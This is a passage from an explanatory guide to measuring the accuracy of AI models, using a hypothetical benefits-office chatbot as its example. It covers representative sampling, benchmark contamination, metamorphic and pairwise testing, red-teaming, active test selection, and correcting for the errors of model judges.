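| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

Many dependencies are looser than this. High-speed lines usually have long, gentle sections, and urban lines have short, sharply curved ones. The modeller puts the values of each property in order and marks the relation between the two properties as "linear". The algorithm then shifts as much probability as it can towards the matching combinations without changing the totals for either property. This is a transport problem, in which the goal is to move a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. A noise setting controls how strict the relation is and can allow, for example, occasional fog when the sun is high.

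The result is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which each property's distribution depends on the properties before it. To generate a test case, a computer first draws the type of line, then track sections that suit it, then the other properties. A test case might begin with a short section curving left, followed by a long, almost straight one. The computer then replaces each class with an exact value. If "fast" means 50 to 150 kilometres an hour, it might pick 87. Finally, a simulator turns the description into images for the detection system.

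Wiesbrock calculates the network's conditional probabilities with algorithms instead of writing them by hand, mainly because this makes the model easier to maintain. If "long" were split into two classes, every table that refers to it would need revising, and the algorithms can recalculate those tables. However, the model's quality depends on its assumptions. His demonstration assumes that cars don't slow down as they approach the railway, and it uses several uniform distributions for simplicity. A research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to generate scenes for testing an object detector, but Wiesbrock leaves a detailed trial on a concrete AI system, and a comparison with conventional methods, for later work.

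### Why equal coverage gives the wrong rate

Engineers often reduce the number of tests by choosing cases so that, for instance, every pair of property values occurs at least once. This combinatorial selection can be good at finding failures. Wiesbrock objects to computing an unweighted accuracy rate from the results, because the selection makes rare and common values about equally frequent. The accuracy then reflects the proportions in the test set rather than those in the customer's use.

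Wiesbrock and Großmann tested the objection on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians in photographs. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. A test set that gave all attribute values equal weight produced a clearly different figure. The results came much closer to the developer's when the researchers matched the frequency of each attribute, and closer still when they also modelled how the attributes depend on one another. Taking the frequencies from the photographs or estimating them from public statistics and the researchers' own experience made little difference. This is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate frequencies before a system is in use. However, all the test sets came from the network's own training data, so the experiment shows that rough estimates can reproduce a developer's figure, but does not show that they predict accuracy in real use.

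A tester can still use an existing combinatorial test set by assigning each case to a stratum and weighting it by the stratum's share of use divided by its share of the test set. In the office's set of 900, each routine question would count 2.1 times, each question about a person's own case 0.75 times and each urgent one 0.15 times. This works only if the test set contains cases from every stratum that matters, since weighting cannot make up for a stratum with no cases. Weighting also changes the standard error, so the tester has to recalculate it.

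### When test questions leak into training

Even a test set with the right proportions will mislead if the model learned the answers in training. This is called contamination, and it is now a serious problem for public test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, language models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test sets, with their answers, although none were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

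The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. The average of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh. A model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, so the true inflation is probably smaller than 16.6 points. But a model that doesn't recite a test set may still have trained on it.

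To measure the effect directly, a researcher has to control what the model learns. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, made 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. He trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Knowing the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the gain remained when he reworded the tasks, and some remained when he changed their structure. These figures can't be used to correct contaminated scores in general, because the effect varied with the model and the kind of task, and the training data repeated each fact many times.

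Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for the test's wording, which misses items that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that matched test problems in meaning. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

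They also trained models on a mixture in which four items in 10,000 had the same meaning as questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training data. In related experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Holding back half of a public benchmark or rewording its questions is therefore weak protection against inflated scores.

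Questions that have never been public are safer. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, for some tasks, every leading model the company examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem. It recommends writing test items privately, protecting published ones with passwords, and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that help developers filter test files out of their training data. However, questions that are kept secret can still be flawed. OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in it were broken.

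The benefits office has a lower risk of leakage, because residents' enquiries have presumably never been on the public web. But they can still leak. A member of staff may paste some into the assistant's instructions as examples, or the supplier may keep the questions it receives during a test and train its next model on them, which the contract should forbid. The office should also split questions between the development and test sets by resident rather than by message, since someone who gets a poor reply will often ask the same thing again.

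Testers should not delete repeated questions within the test set just because they look alike. If hundreds of residents ask when the office opens, keeping only one copy would make that question look rare.

### Answers that go out of date

Test sets also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers in five popular test sets with current information from the web, looking only at questions whose answers can change over time. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date. These figures are approximate because the automatic search was right only about 90% of the time when people checked it. For example, one stored answer gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong on 24% of one set's time-sensitive questions although its answers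 were up to date.

An old answer key can also hide errors. If the assistant's database and the test set both contain last year's rent ceiling, replies that give the old figure will pass. The office can prevent this by recording the rule behind each answer and the date someone last checked the answer. When a rule changes, staff can find and correct the affected answers without going through all 900.

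### NIST's blind tests

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, AITE, uses hidden tests, which are one remedy for contamination. A data provider gives NIST a task and an original data set that others cannot access. Developers submit models, and NIST publishes the models' scores with measures of uncertainty. According to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period began in August 2026.

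The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which combine images with text: 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on public safety events. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered a single unnamed example model. Its average error rate on the genetic task was 56% (95% confidence interval 55% to 57%), compared with 50% for tossing a coin. A developer has little reason to train a model on a public test set that produces such a result, but blind data make a later improvement easier to believe.

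Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can stay away. Blind data can also be unrepresentative, since a secret set of 3,000 scenes can have the wrong mix of day and night just as easily as a public one. According to NIST's *FAQs*, nobody should expect similar performance on new data and tasks. The city office could offer its enquiries as a data provider, but NIST is accepting very few new tests in the current phase. Even if NIST accepted the enquiries, the scores would mainly help the office choose a model. The office would still need its own hidden questions to test the assistant with its instructions and rules database.

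## Choosing test cases to expose failures

A test set that matches the proportions of real use can still miss a serious but rare failure. Suppose that when a self-employed resident with a lodger asks about housing support, the benefits assistant often counts the lodger's rent as business income and wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify. This happens five times a week, or once in 2,000 questions. A random sample of 400 questions has an 82% chance of missing it, and even a sample of 300 questions about people's own cases has a 55% chance of missing it. To be 95% sure of catching it by random sampling, the office would have to check about 6,000 replies, which would take 300 hours. An adviser who suspects the problem can write a question to test for it in a minute.

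### Tests of one ability at a time

A behavioural test checks a single ability with questions that the tester writes. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) names three types that can expose systematic failures hidden by overall scores: minimum-functionality, invariance and directional tests.

For a minimum-functionality test, the tester picks an ability that any acceptable system must have and writes a batch of simple questions with known answers. The office might test whether the assistant correctly handles situations that have ended. Testers can write dozens of questions by changing the month and household member in a template such as "I had a lodger, but she moved out in March". No reply should count the lodger's rent. If 30 of 50 replies do, the assistant lacks a basic ability. In a mixed sample, the same problem might appear as one or two errors that nobody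 connects.

An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the advice stays the same. The tester could replace the resident's name with one more common in another ethnic group, or add a few spelling mistakes. If the advice changes, this can reveal discrimination or difficulty handling misspelled text.

In a directional test, the tester changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. If a resident's monthly income rises from 1,200 to 1,500 and nothing else changes, her housing support must not go up. An increase points to a misapplied rule, even if the tester hasn't worked out the correct amount for either income.

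### Metamorphic tests

Invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key because they compare two outputs with each other. The general technique is called metamorphic testing, and Terragni traces it to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. His simplest example is a program that squares numbers. A number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can catch some errors by checking whether the program gives the same output for both, without knowing the correct answer.

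The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input and runs the system on both. A metamorphic relation is a rule *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)), which means that if the inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *R*ₒ. The test fails if they are not. *R*ₒ can be a relation other than equality. For example, if the office joins two residents' questions into one message, the reply should answer both, and a failure would show that the assistant drops part of a long enquiry. Once someone has written a relation, a program can apply it to all 10,000 questions in a week's log.

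*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far. The researchers collected 191 relations from 44 papers, programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average 18% of the tests failed, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations. The researchers inspected more than 900 failures by hand and judged only about 62% to be real faults. In many of the false alarms, the transformation had altered the question too much, for example by misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

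Cho and colleagues had the correct answers for their data, so they could also count the wrong answers that the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the answer to the source input was wrong but the relation held. In about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation failed, so metamorphic tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong source answers. In another 11%, the relation failed although the source answer was right, presumably often because the follow-up answer was wrong. Checking the source answers against an answer key would not reveal those errors.

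The three models are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones. But metamorphic testing will still miss errors that stay the same when the wording changes. If the rules database holds last year's rent ceiling, the assistant will give the same wrong figure however the resident words the question, and every paraphrase test will pass. Metamorphic tests suit errors that appear with some wordings and not others. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations that fit their own system and to track the failure rate over time. False alarms matter less when tracking changes in the rate, as long as their share stays about the same.

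### Boundaries, questions out of scope and past incidents

Benefit rules contain many thresholds, and errors tend to cluster around them. If savings above 10,000 rule out housing support, the tester asks about savings of 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001. She also asks about the day before and the day after a child's eighteenth birthday, and about the date new rates begin. She can find mistakes this way, such as reading "up to 10,000" as "less than 10,000". Such a mistake would affect few residents in a random sample.

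To test the limits of the assistant's task, the office lists subjects the assistant doesn't handle, such as immigration appeals and other cities' benefits, and writes questions about them that resemble the ones it does handle. The office should also ask about things that don't exist, such as a "winter rent bonus", because the assistant's typical failure here is to make up an answer and state it confidently. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its tests of in-car assistants, which can make up a restaurant that isn't in the database. When no restaurant fits the driver's request, an empty list of results gets full marks for content. Each question outside the assistant's task needs a similar one inside it, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would pass.

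Past incidents make good test cases because they show that a failure can happen. Staff take a complaint or an adviser's correction, find the question that caused it and remove the personal details. Then they write variants that are phrased differently or involve other amounts and households, because a fix may work only for the original wording. Other organisations' incidents can help too. After New York's chatbot gave illegal advice, the office might ask its own assistant whether a landlord may turn away tenants who receive housing support. A collection of incidents can show that an old failure has returned, but it omits failures that nobody noticed or reported.

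### Covering every pair of factors

Some failures appear only when several circumstances coincide, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take more than 20 days, not counting the time needed to check the replies.

Combinatorial testing, a poor basis for an accuracy rate, is useful here because it covers all combinations of a few factors at a time with far fewer cases. The set of cases is called a covering array. The most common form is pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values and which *SeqTG* (2026) describes as particularly popular in industry. Suppose the office chooses four factors with three values each: the benefit, the household, the resident's work and the wording of the question. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81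 combinations, but nine cases cover all pairs:

| Case | Benefit | Household | Work | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Housing | One adult | Employed | Plain |
| 2 | Housing | Couple | Self-employed | Misspelt |
| 3 | Housing | Lodger | No work | Vague |
| 4 | Child | One adult | Self-employed | Vague |
| 5 | Child | Couple | No work | Plain |
| 6 | Child | Lodger | Employed | Misspelt |
| 7 | Emergency | One adult | No work | Misspelt |
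| 8 | Emergency | Couple | Employed | Vague |
| 9 | Emergency | Lodger | Self-employed | Plain |

Four factors with three values each form six pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each test case covers six of these combinations, so nine is the fewest cases that can cover them all. The tester then writes a question for each case. If some combinations can't occur, she has to exclude them and may need extra cases to cover the rest.

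According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. Pairwise testing would reveal an assistant that mishandles lodgers whenever the resident is self-employed, because case 9 combines the two. It would miss the failure described at the start, which also depends on the question being about housing support, because no row contains all three values. Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes 27 cases, a third of the total.

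A language model's replies vary, so one question per row is also too few. If the assistant fails on a combination half the time, a single question misses the fault half the time, while five different questions have a 97% chance of catching it.

### Automated search and red-teaming

Unlike a covering array, which is fixed before testing begins, a guided search uses the replies so far to choose the next tests. Sorokin and colleagues describe each test by features such as topic, politeness and spelling mistakes, and begin with 20 random combinations. A language model turns each combination into a request, the system under test answers, and a scoring program rates the answer. The search keeps the tests with the worst scores, swaps features between them, changes some at random and repeats. For the benefits assistant, it might combine the lodger from one poorly answered question with the self-employment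 from another, and so test a case that nobody had thought of.

The researchers compared this search with random testing and with an array covering combinations of four features. They tested in-car assistants that find places to visit or control functions such as heating and windows, including systems from BMW. These are the average numbers of failures that each method found in two hours when the assistants ran on GPT-5:

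| System | Plain search | Search rewarded for variety | Four-way array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 209 | 116 | 49 | 56 |
| Navigation, BMW | 191 | 142 | 126 | 123 |
| Car control, open-source | 133 | 76 | 66 | 40 |

On BMW's car-control system with GPT-5, search did not find significantly more failures than random testing. The four-way array did little better than random testing on navigation, although it clearly helped with the open-source car controls.

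A high count can also consist largely of repeats, because plain search concentrates on the area where it has already found failures. To correct for this, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into types and took equally large samples of each method's failures. On open-source navigation, averaged over three models, the plain search's samples covered 75% of the types, compared with 82% for random testing and 86% for the search rewarded for variety. Developers usually learn more from the first example of a new fault than from another example of a known one, so the failures counted in the third column may be more useful, even though there are fewer of them.

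Some of the failures are probably scoring errors. The navigation scores rely partly on a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human raters, this judge reached 0.71 for navigation replies and 0.96 for car control. A search for low scores will also find requests where the judge scored a good reply too low, so people should check a sample of the failures before acting on the count.

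An automated search can only combine features that somebody has listed, whereas in red-teaming, people try to make the system fail in any way they can think of. The office could ask one tester to obtain another resident's details and a second to get a false claim approved, over a long conversation if necessary. When an attack succeeds, the tester records the exact messages and repeats them to see how often the attack works. Red-teaming is well suited to testing for deliberate misuse and tricks that nobody foresaw. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill and time, so a short session that finds no failures is weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

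### Letting earlier results choose the next case

If the office has plenty of logged questions but little time to check replies, it can try to pick the questions the model is most likely to have answered wrongly. It can give each question a risk score in advance, for instance a higher score where the model was less confident in its reply, and favour questions with high scores. Adaptive selection updates the choice as results come in. The advisers might check ten replies on each topic, then check more on the topics with many errors and a few more on the others.

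A simpler adaptive method relies only on how different the inputs are. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, repeatedly choose the input least similar to those the system has already handled correctly. Across 46 tasks, their best version improved a measure of how early failures appear by an average of 7.24% over random order, and by up to 34.3%. On some tasks, including one with logic puzzles, it did worse than random order.

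Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how many more failures selection finds for the same amount of checking. They used models that classify computer code and allowed each method 200 labelled cases, meaning cases whose correct answer the tester has obtained:

| Task | Failures found at random | Failures found by the best method | Extra failures per 100 labelled cases |
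|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising code that does the same job | 41 | 97 | 28 |
| Recognising code that needs tidying up | 80 | 126 | 23 |
| Recognising security flaws | 77 | 95 | 9 |

These figures are favourable because the table shows, for each task, the best of 84 pairings of a selection method with a risk signal. Nobody could have identified the best pairing beforehand, and it differed between tasks. An office that has to choose in advance should expect a smaller gain. Most of these models were also wrong on at least a quarter of cases and chose from fixed categories, whereas the assistant writes its replies freely and gets 3.5% of them wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the methods would find the assistant's wrong replies.

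### Recovering the error rate from a skewed sample

The share of errors in such a sample is far higher than in real use. But if the office knows each question's chance of selection, it can correct for this. It gives each checked reply an importance weight, which is 1 divided by that chance. Let *N* be the number of questions in the log, *y*ᵢ be 1 if reply *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ be the probability that question *i* enters the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the error rate is

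(1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the checked replies. If a question had a 1 in 30 chance of selection, it stands for 30 questions in the log.

Suppose a program flags 1,000 of the week's 10,000 questions as risky. Of these, 200 have wrong replies, compared with 150 of the other 9,000. The office draws 300 questions at random from each group:

| Group | Questions in the log | Checked | Chance of selection | Wrong replies found | Weight | Estimated wrong replies |
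|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 60 | 3.33 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 300 | 0.033 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | | 65 | | 350 |

The raw error rate is 65 out of 600, or 10.8%. The weighted error rate is 350 out of 10,000, or 3.5%, which matches the true rate. A simple random sample of 600 would typically contain only 21 wrong replies. Here the skewed sample also gives a slightly more precise estimate, with a standard error of about 0.70 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for the simple random sample. With only two groups, this is the same calculation as for a stratified sample, but the formula also works when every question has its own chance of selection.

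The correction becomes unreliable when some questions had a very small chance of selection. If the office checked 570 flagged questions and only 30 others, it would find about 115 wrong replies, but each error among the 30 would count as 300. There is a 60% chance that the 30 would contain no errors, which would give an estimated error rate of about 2%. A single error among them would raise the estimate to about 5%. As with strata, no weight can make up for questions that had no chance of selection. The formula also doesn't work for questions that a tester or a search program invented, because they have no known probability of selection from real use.

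In adaptive selection, the chances change after every result, so the weights need a different formula. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, give the *m*-th of *M* chosen questions the weight

1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1),

where *q*ₘ is the chance that the question had of being picked at that step. If all remaining questions had the same chance, the weight is 1. For the first of 600 picks from 10,000 questions, it is about 0.25 if the question had five times the average chance and about 4.8 if it had a fifth of it. The estimate is the average of the weighted results.

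Berrada and colleagues used a small model to predict where a larger one would do badly on text-classification tasks. Their estimates of the larger model's performance had a median error 32% lower than estimates from random samples of the same size. The method did poorly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the data. Searching for surprising answers will presumably turn up many mislabelled items.

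The evidence is less encouraging for generated answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same weights to four benchmarks with written answers and found no improvement over random sampling. The small model often gave wrong estimates of which questions would be hard for the large one, and the weights magnified these errors. Stratified sampling worked better. The researchers ran the small model ten times on each question, grouped questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied, and drew questions at random from each group. This reached the same precision as random sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the saving may be different for advice to residents.

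A method that is good at finding failures can be poor at estimating their rate. The method that found 97 failures for Asgari and colleagues gave accuracy estimates that were typically off by 9.4 percentage points, even after correction, compared with 2.5 points for random sampling. The methods that gave the best accuracy estimates found about as many failures as random sampling did. If the office needs a reliable failure rate for the launch decision, it should reserve part of the advisers' time for a sample designed to measure that rate.

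### Coverage of a network's internal activations

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests run, because a test can't reveal a bug in code it doesn't run. Researchers have applied this idea to neural networks, which consist of many small computing units called neurons. A neuron's output is its activation, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Later measures also consider how strongly neurons activate or which ones activate together. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a tool that generates inputs to cover combinations of neurons. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and the paper warns that covering combinations can take a lot of computing on large models.

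The comparison with lines of code is weak. A line does one specific thing, but a network's behaviour comes from many neurons working together, and activating each neuron once shows little about what it does in other combinations. A set of test questions can also reach high coverage without including a self-employed resident with a lodger. The office could rarely measure coverage anyway, because suppliers of commercial models seldom give customers access to the activations.

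Internal activations may be more useful for choosing individual cases. In tests by Asgari and colleagues, the methods that found 97 and 126 failures both used a signal that compares an input's activations with those of training examples. The signal is high when the input is far from examples of the category the model chose and close to examples of another. On security flaws, however, the signal was little better than random selection.

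Wiesbrock accepts that tests based on a network's internals can point to systematic errors. But he objects that these tests, like combinatorial and metamorphic tests, take no account of how often each situation occurs in use. The office could cover all 54 pairs, or 95% of the neurons, and still not know whether 1% or 10% of residents get wrong advice. That is a good reason not to quote coverage as evidence of reliability, but the tests can still be used to find faults.

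Once the office has found a fault, it can check how often the situation arises. Suppose it searches three months of logs for questions about housing support from self-employed residents with lodgers, and finds 130, or ten a week. If the advisers judge half of the replies wrong, the fault affects about five residents a week.

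## Deciding whether each output is right

To measure any of the error rates discussed so far, someone has to be able to tell a wrong reply from a right one. That is easy when the question is about opening times, but two experienced advisers may disagree about a reply on rent arrears. The measured error rate then depends on who checks the replies and what they count as wrong.

### Ways to score a reply

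The cheapest method is an exact check, in which a program looks for something the reply must contain. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 2* gives an example for SNAP, the US food benefit. If someone asks for the most a single person can receive, the reply should include "$292". Exact checks give the same result every time and cost almost nothing, so the office can run them after every change. They suit amounts, dates and links. But a reply that describes $292 as last year's amount would also pass, and few questions about a person's own case can be answered with a single figure.

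A reference answer is a stored correct answer that a person or program compares with the reply. This method allows for different wording, but a good reply that the test's author didn't think of can lose marks. Testers often use a list of criteria instead. For Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), policy experts validated such lists for 459 scenarios about SNAP. In October the best model scored 77%.

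Expert reviewers can assess unusual cases that no answer key covers, but at three minutes a reply they can check only a small share. A model judge can score all 10,000 replies in a week. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that model judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and that when they compare two replies, the order can affect the verdict. Scoring each reply separately avoids the order effect.

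The office could also wait and see what happens to the resident. If she applies as advised and receives the payment, the advice was probably right. This method comes closest to measuring what the office cares about, but it takes months, and the office may refuse an application for reasons unrelated to the advice. It also misses some of the worst errors, because a resident who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify will probably never apply.

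Most teams combine several methods. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how a team tested each change with model judges and other automatic measures, while experts read conversation logs to find problems the measures had missed. The Government Digital Service puts the assistant's accuracy at 90%, based on both expert and automated assessment, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark.

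### Writing a scoring guide

A scoring guide should first define what reviewers are scoring, such as the first reply or the whole conversation. In Vals AI's tests without web search, models averaged 28% when they had to answer at once and 53% when they could ask follow-up questions. If the office scores only the first reply, it will penalise the assistant for asking whether the resident has a lodger.

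The guide then breaks "right" into yes-or-no questions. Does the reply give the current rule? Does it mention the facts the answer depends on? Does it give a workable next step? Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 3* lists several such facts that a good adviser would consider, including local policy differences and household make-up. The guide also needs a rule for combining the answers. The office might count a reply as wrong if it contains a false statement about entitlement or omits something that would change what the resident does.

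Two advisers should separately try out a draft of the guide on the same 50 or so replies. Where they disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the guide is unclear. Disagreements caused by an unclear guide show what to add to it. Examples of borderline replies usually help more than longer definitions. The guide should stay fixed once the real test begins.

Criteria written in advance can still miss what makes an answer good. For this reason, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked physicians to compare two answers side by side. This works well for choosing between suppliers, but it can't show whether the better answer is good enough. The office allows at most 5% of replies to be wrong, so it needs to judge whether each reply is right or wrong.

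### Agreement between reviewers

Suppose two advisers check the same 200 replies. Each marks 10 as wrong, but only 6 replies are in both sets. They agree on 192 of the 200, or 96%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an adviser who passed every reply without reading it would agree with either of them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each adviser marked 5% of replies as wrong at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of replies. With an observed agreement of 96%, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.58.

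Calculating agreement separately for each criterion is useful because an average can hide the criteria on which scores are unreliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria.

A third adviser can settle the replies that reviewers disagree on, but the office should keep the original verdicts. If reviewers disagree on 4% of replies, a difference of one percentage point between two versions of the assistant may reflect only how the third adviser tends to decide.

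### Recording severity

Marking each output right or wrong doesn't show how large the errors are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, since superseded, write 20 scripts for a statistics competition from 2016. Three scripts didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, while two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Under pass-or-fail scoring, those two would have received the same mark as a script that narrowly failed.

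The office could record three levels, based on what would happen if the resident acted on the reply:

| Severity | Likely consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Inconvenience | Wrong opening time |
| Serious | A delay or a smaller payment that the office can put right | Wrong form for child allowance |
| Critical | Loss that is hard to reverse | Wrong deadline for stopping an eviction |

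Counting the errors at each level separately is clearer than combining them into one score, say with 1 point for a minor error and 100 for a critical one, because the score depends on weights that nobody can justify precisely. An update that reduced the week's errors from 350 to 300 but raised the critical ones from 10 to 25 would look like an improvement in the error rate, but the office should reject it.

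### How a judge's mistakes distort the error rate

Suppose the office has a model judge score all 10,000 replies. The judge flags 80% of the wrong replies (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of the right ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Right replies | 290 | 9,360 | 9,650 |
| All | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

The judge marks 5.7% of replies as wrong, but only 3.5% are. It flags 290 right replies and misses only 70 wrong ones, because right replies are much more common. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure is 5.2% to 6.1%, which is entirely above the office's 5% limit, so the office would confidently reject an assistant that meets the limit.

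The distortion also varies with the true error rate. If the judge is equally accurate on all kinds of question, it reports an error rate of 4.5% instead of 2% for routine questions, but 12.2% instead of 12% for urgent ones. The assistant's weakness on urgent questions therefore stands out less than it should. Above a true error rate of 13%, this judge would report too few errors.

If the office knows the judge's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, it can work backwards. Let *e* be the true error rate and *r* the reported one. The judge flags a share *s* of the wrong replies and a share 1 − *c* of the right ones, so

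*r* = *se* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*) = (*s* + *c* − 1)*e* + (1 − *c*).

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*r* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.057 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.027/0.77, or 3.5%. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. That paper defines sensitivity as the share of right answers that the judge marks as right, so *s* and *c* swap places in its version of the formula.

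In practice, the office has to estimate *s* and *c* by having an adviser check some of the same replies. Small mistakes in specificity matter a great deal. If the office put it at 96%, the corrected error rate would be 2.2%, and at 98% it would be 4.7%. Misjudging sensitivity by ten points either way would only move the result to 3.1% or 4.0%. If *n* is the number of replies with only the judge's verdict, and the adviser's sample contains *m*₁ wrong replies and *m*₀ right ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

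[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *e*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *e*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀]/(*s* + *c* − 1)².

With 400 checked replies, of which 14 are wrong, the corrected estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 1.23 percentage points. The 400 checks alone would give a standard error of 0.92 points, so the office would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human votes alone. On an easier benchmark, even a small judge was accurate enough.

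### Reusing a judge's error rates

The judge's accuracy can change when the assistant is updated, so the office needs to measure it again for each version. Suppose an update makes the replies more fluent but no more accurate, and the judge now catches only 60% of the wrong ones. The reported error rate falls to 5.0%, and correcting it with the old accuracy figures gives 2.6%. The office would wrongly conclude that a quarter of the errors had gone.

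*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. It summarises a judge's quality as *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using shared error rates to compare two models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared conclusive. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, a judge met the standard for replacing a reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by language models. The adviser should therefore check replies from the version under test.

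Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is more optimistic about comparing a model before and after a change, because a judge's constant biases cancel out. This is a good reason to use the same judge for both versions, but the biases won't fully cancel out if the change alters the judge's error rates. The office can't know whether that has happened without fresh human labels.

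### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's verdicts without requiring them to be accurate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data that combine a few careful measurements with many machine predictions. The office has an adviser check a random sample of replies, and the judge scores these and all the others. The estimated error rate is

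adviser's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate in the sample).

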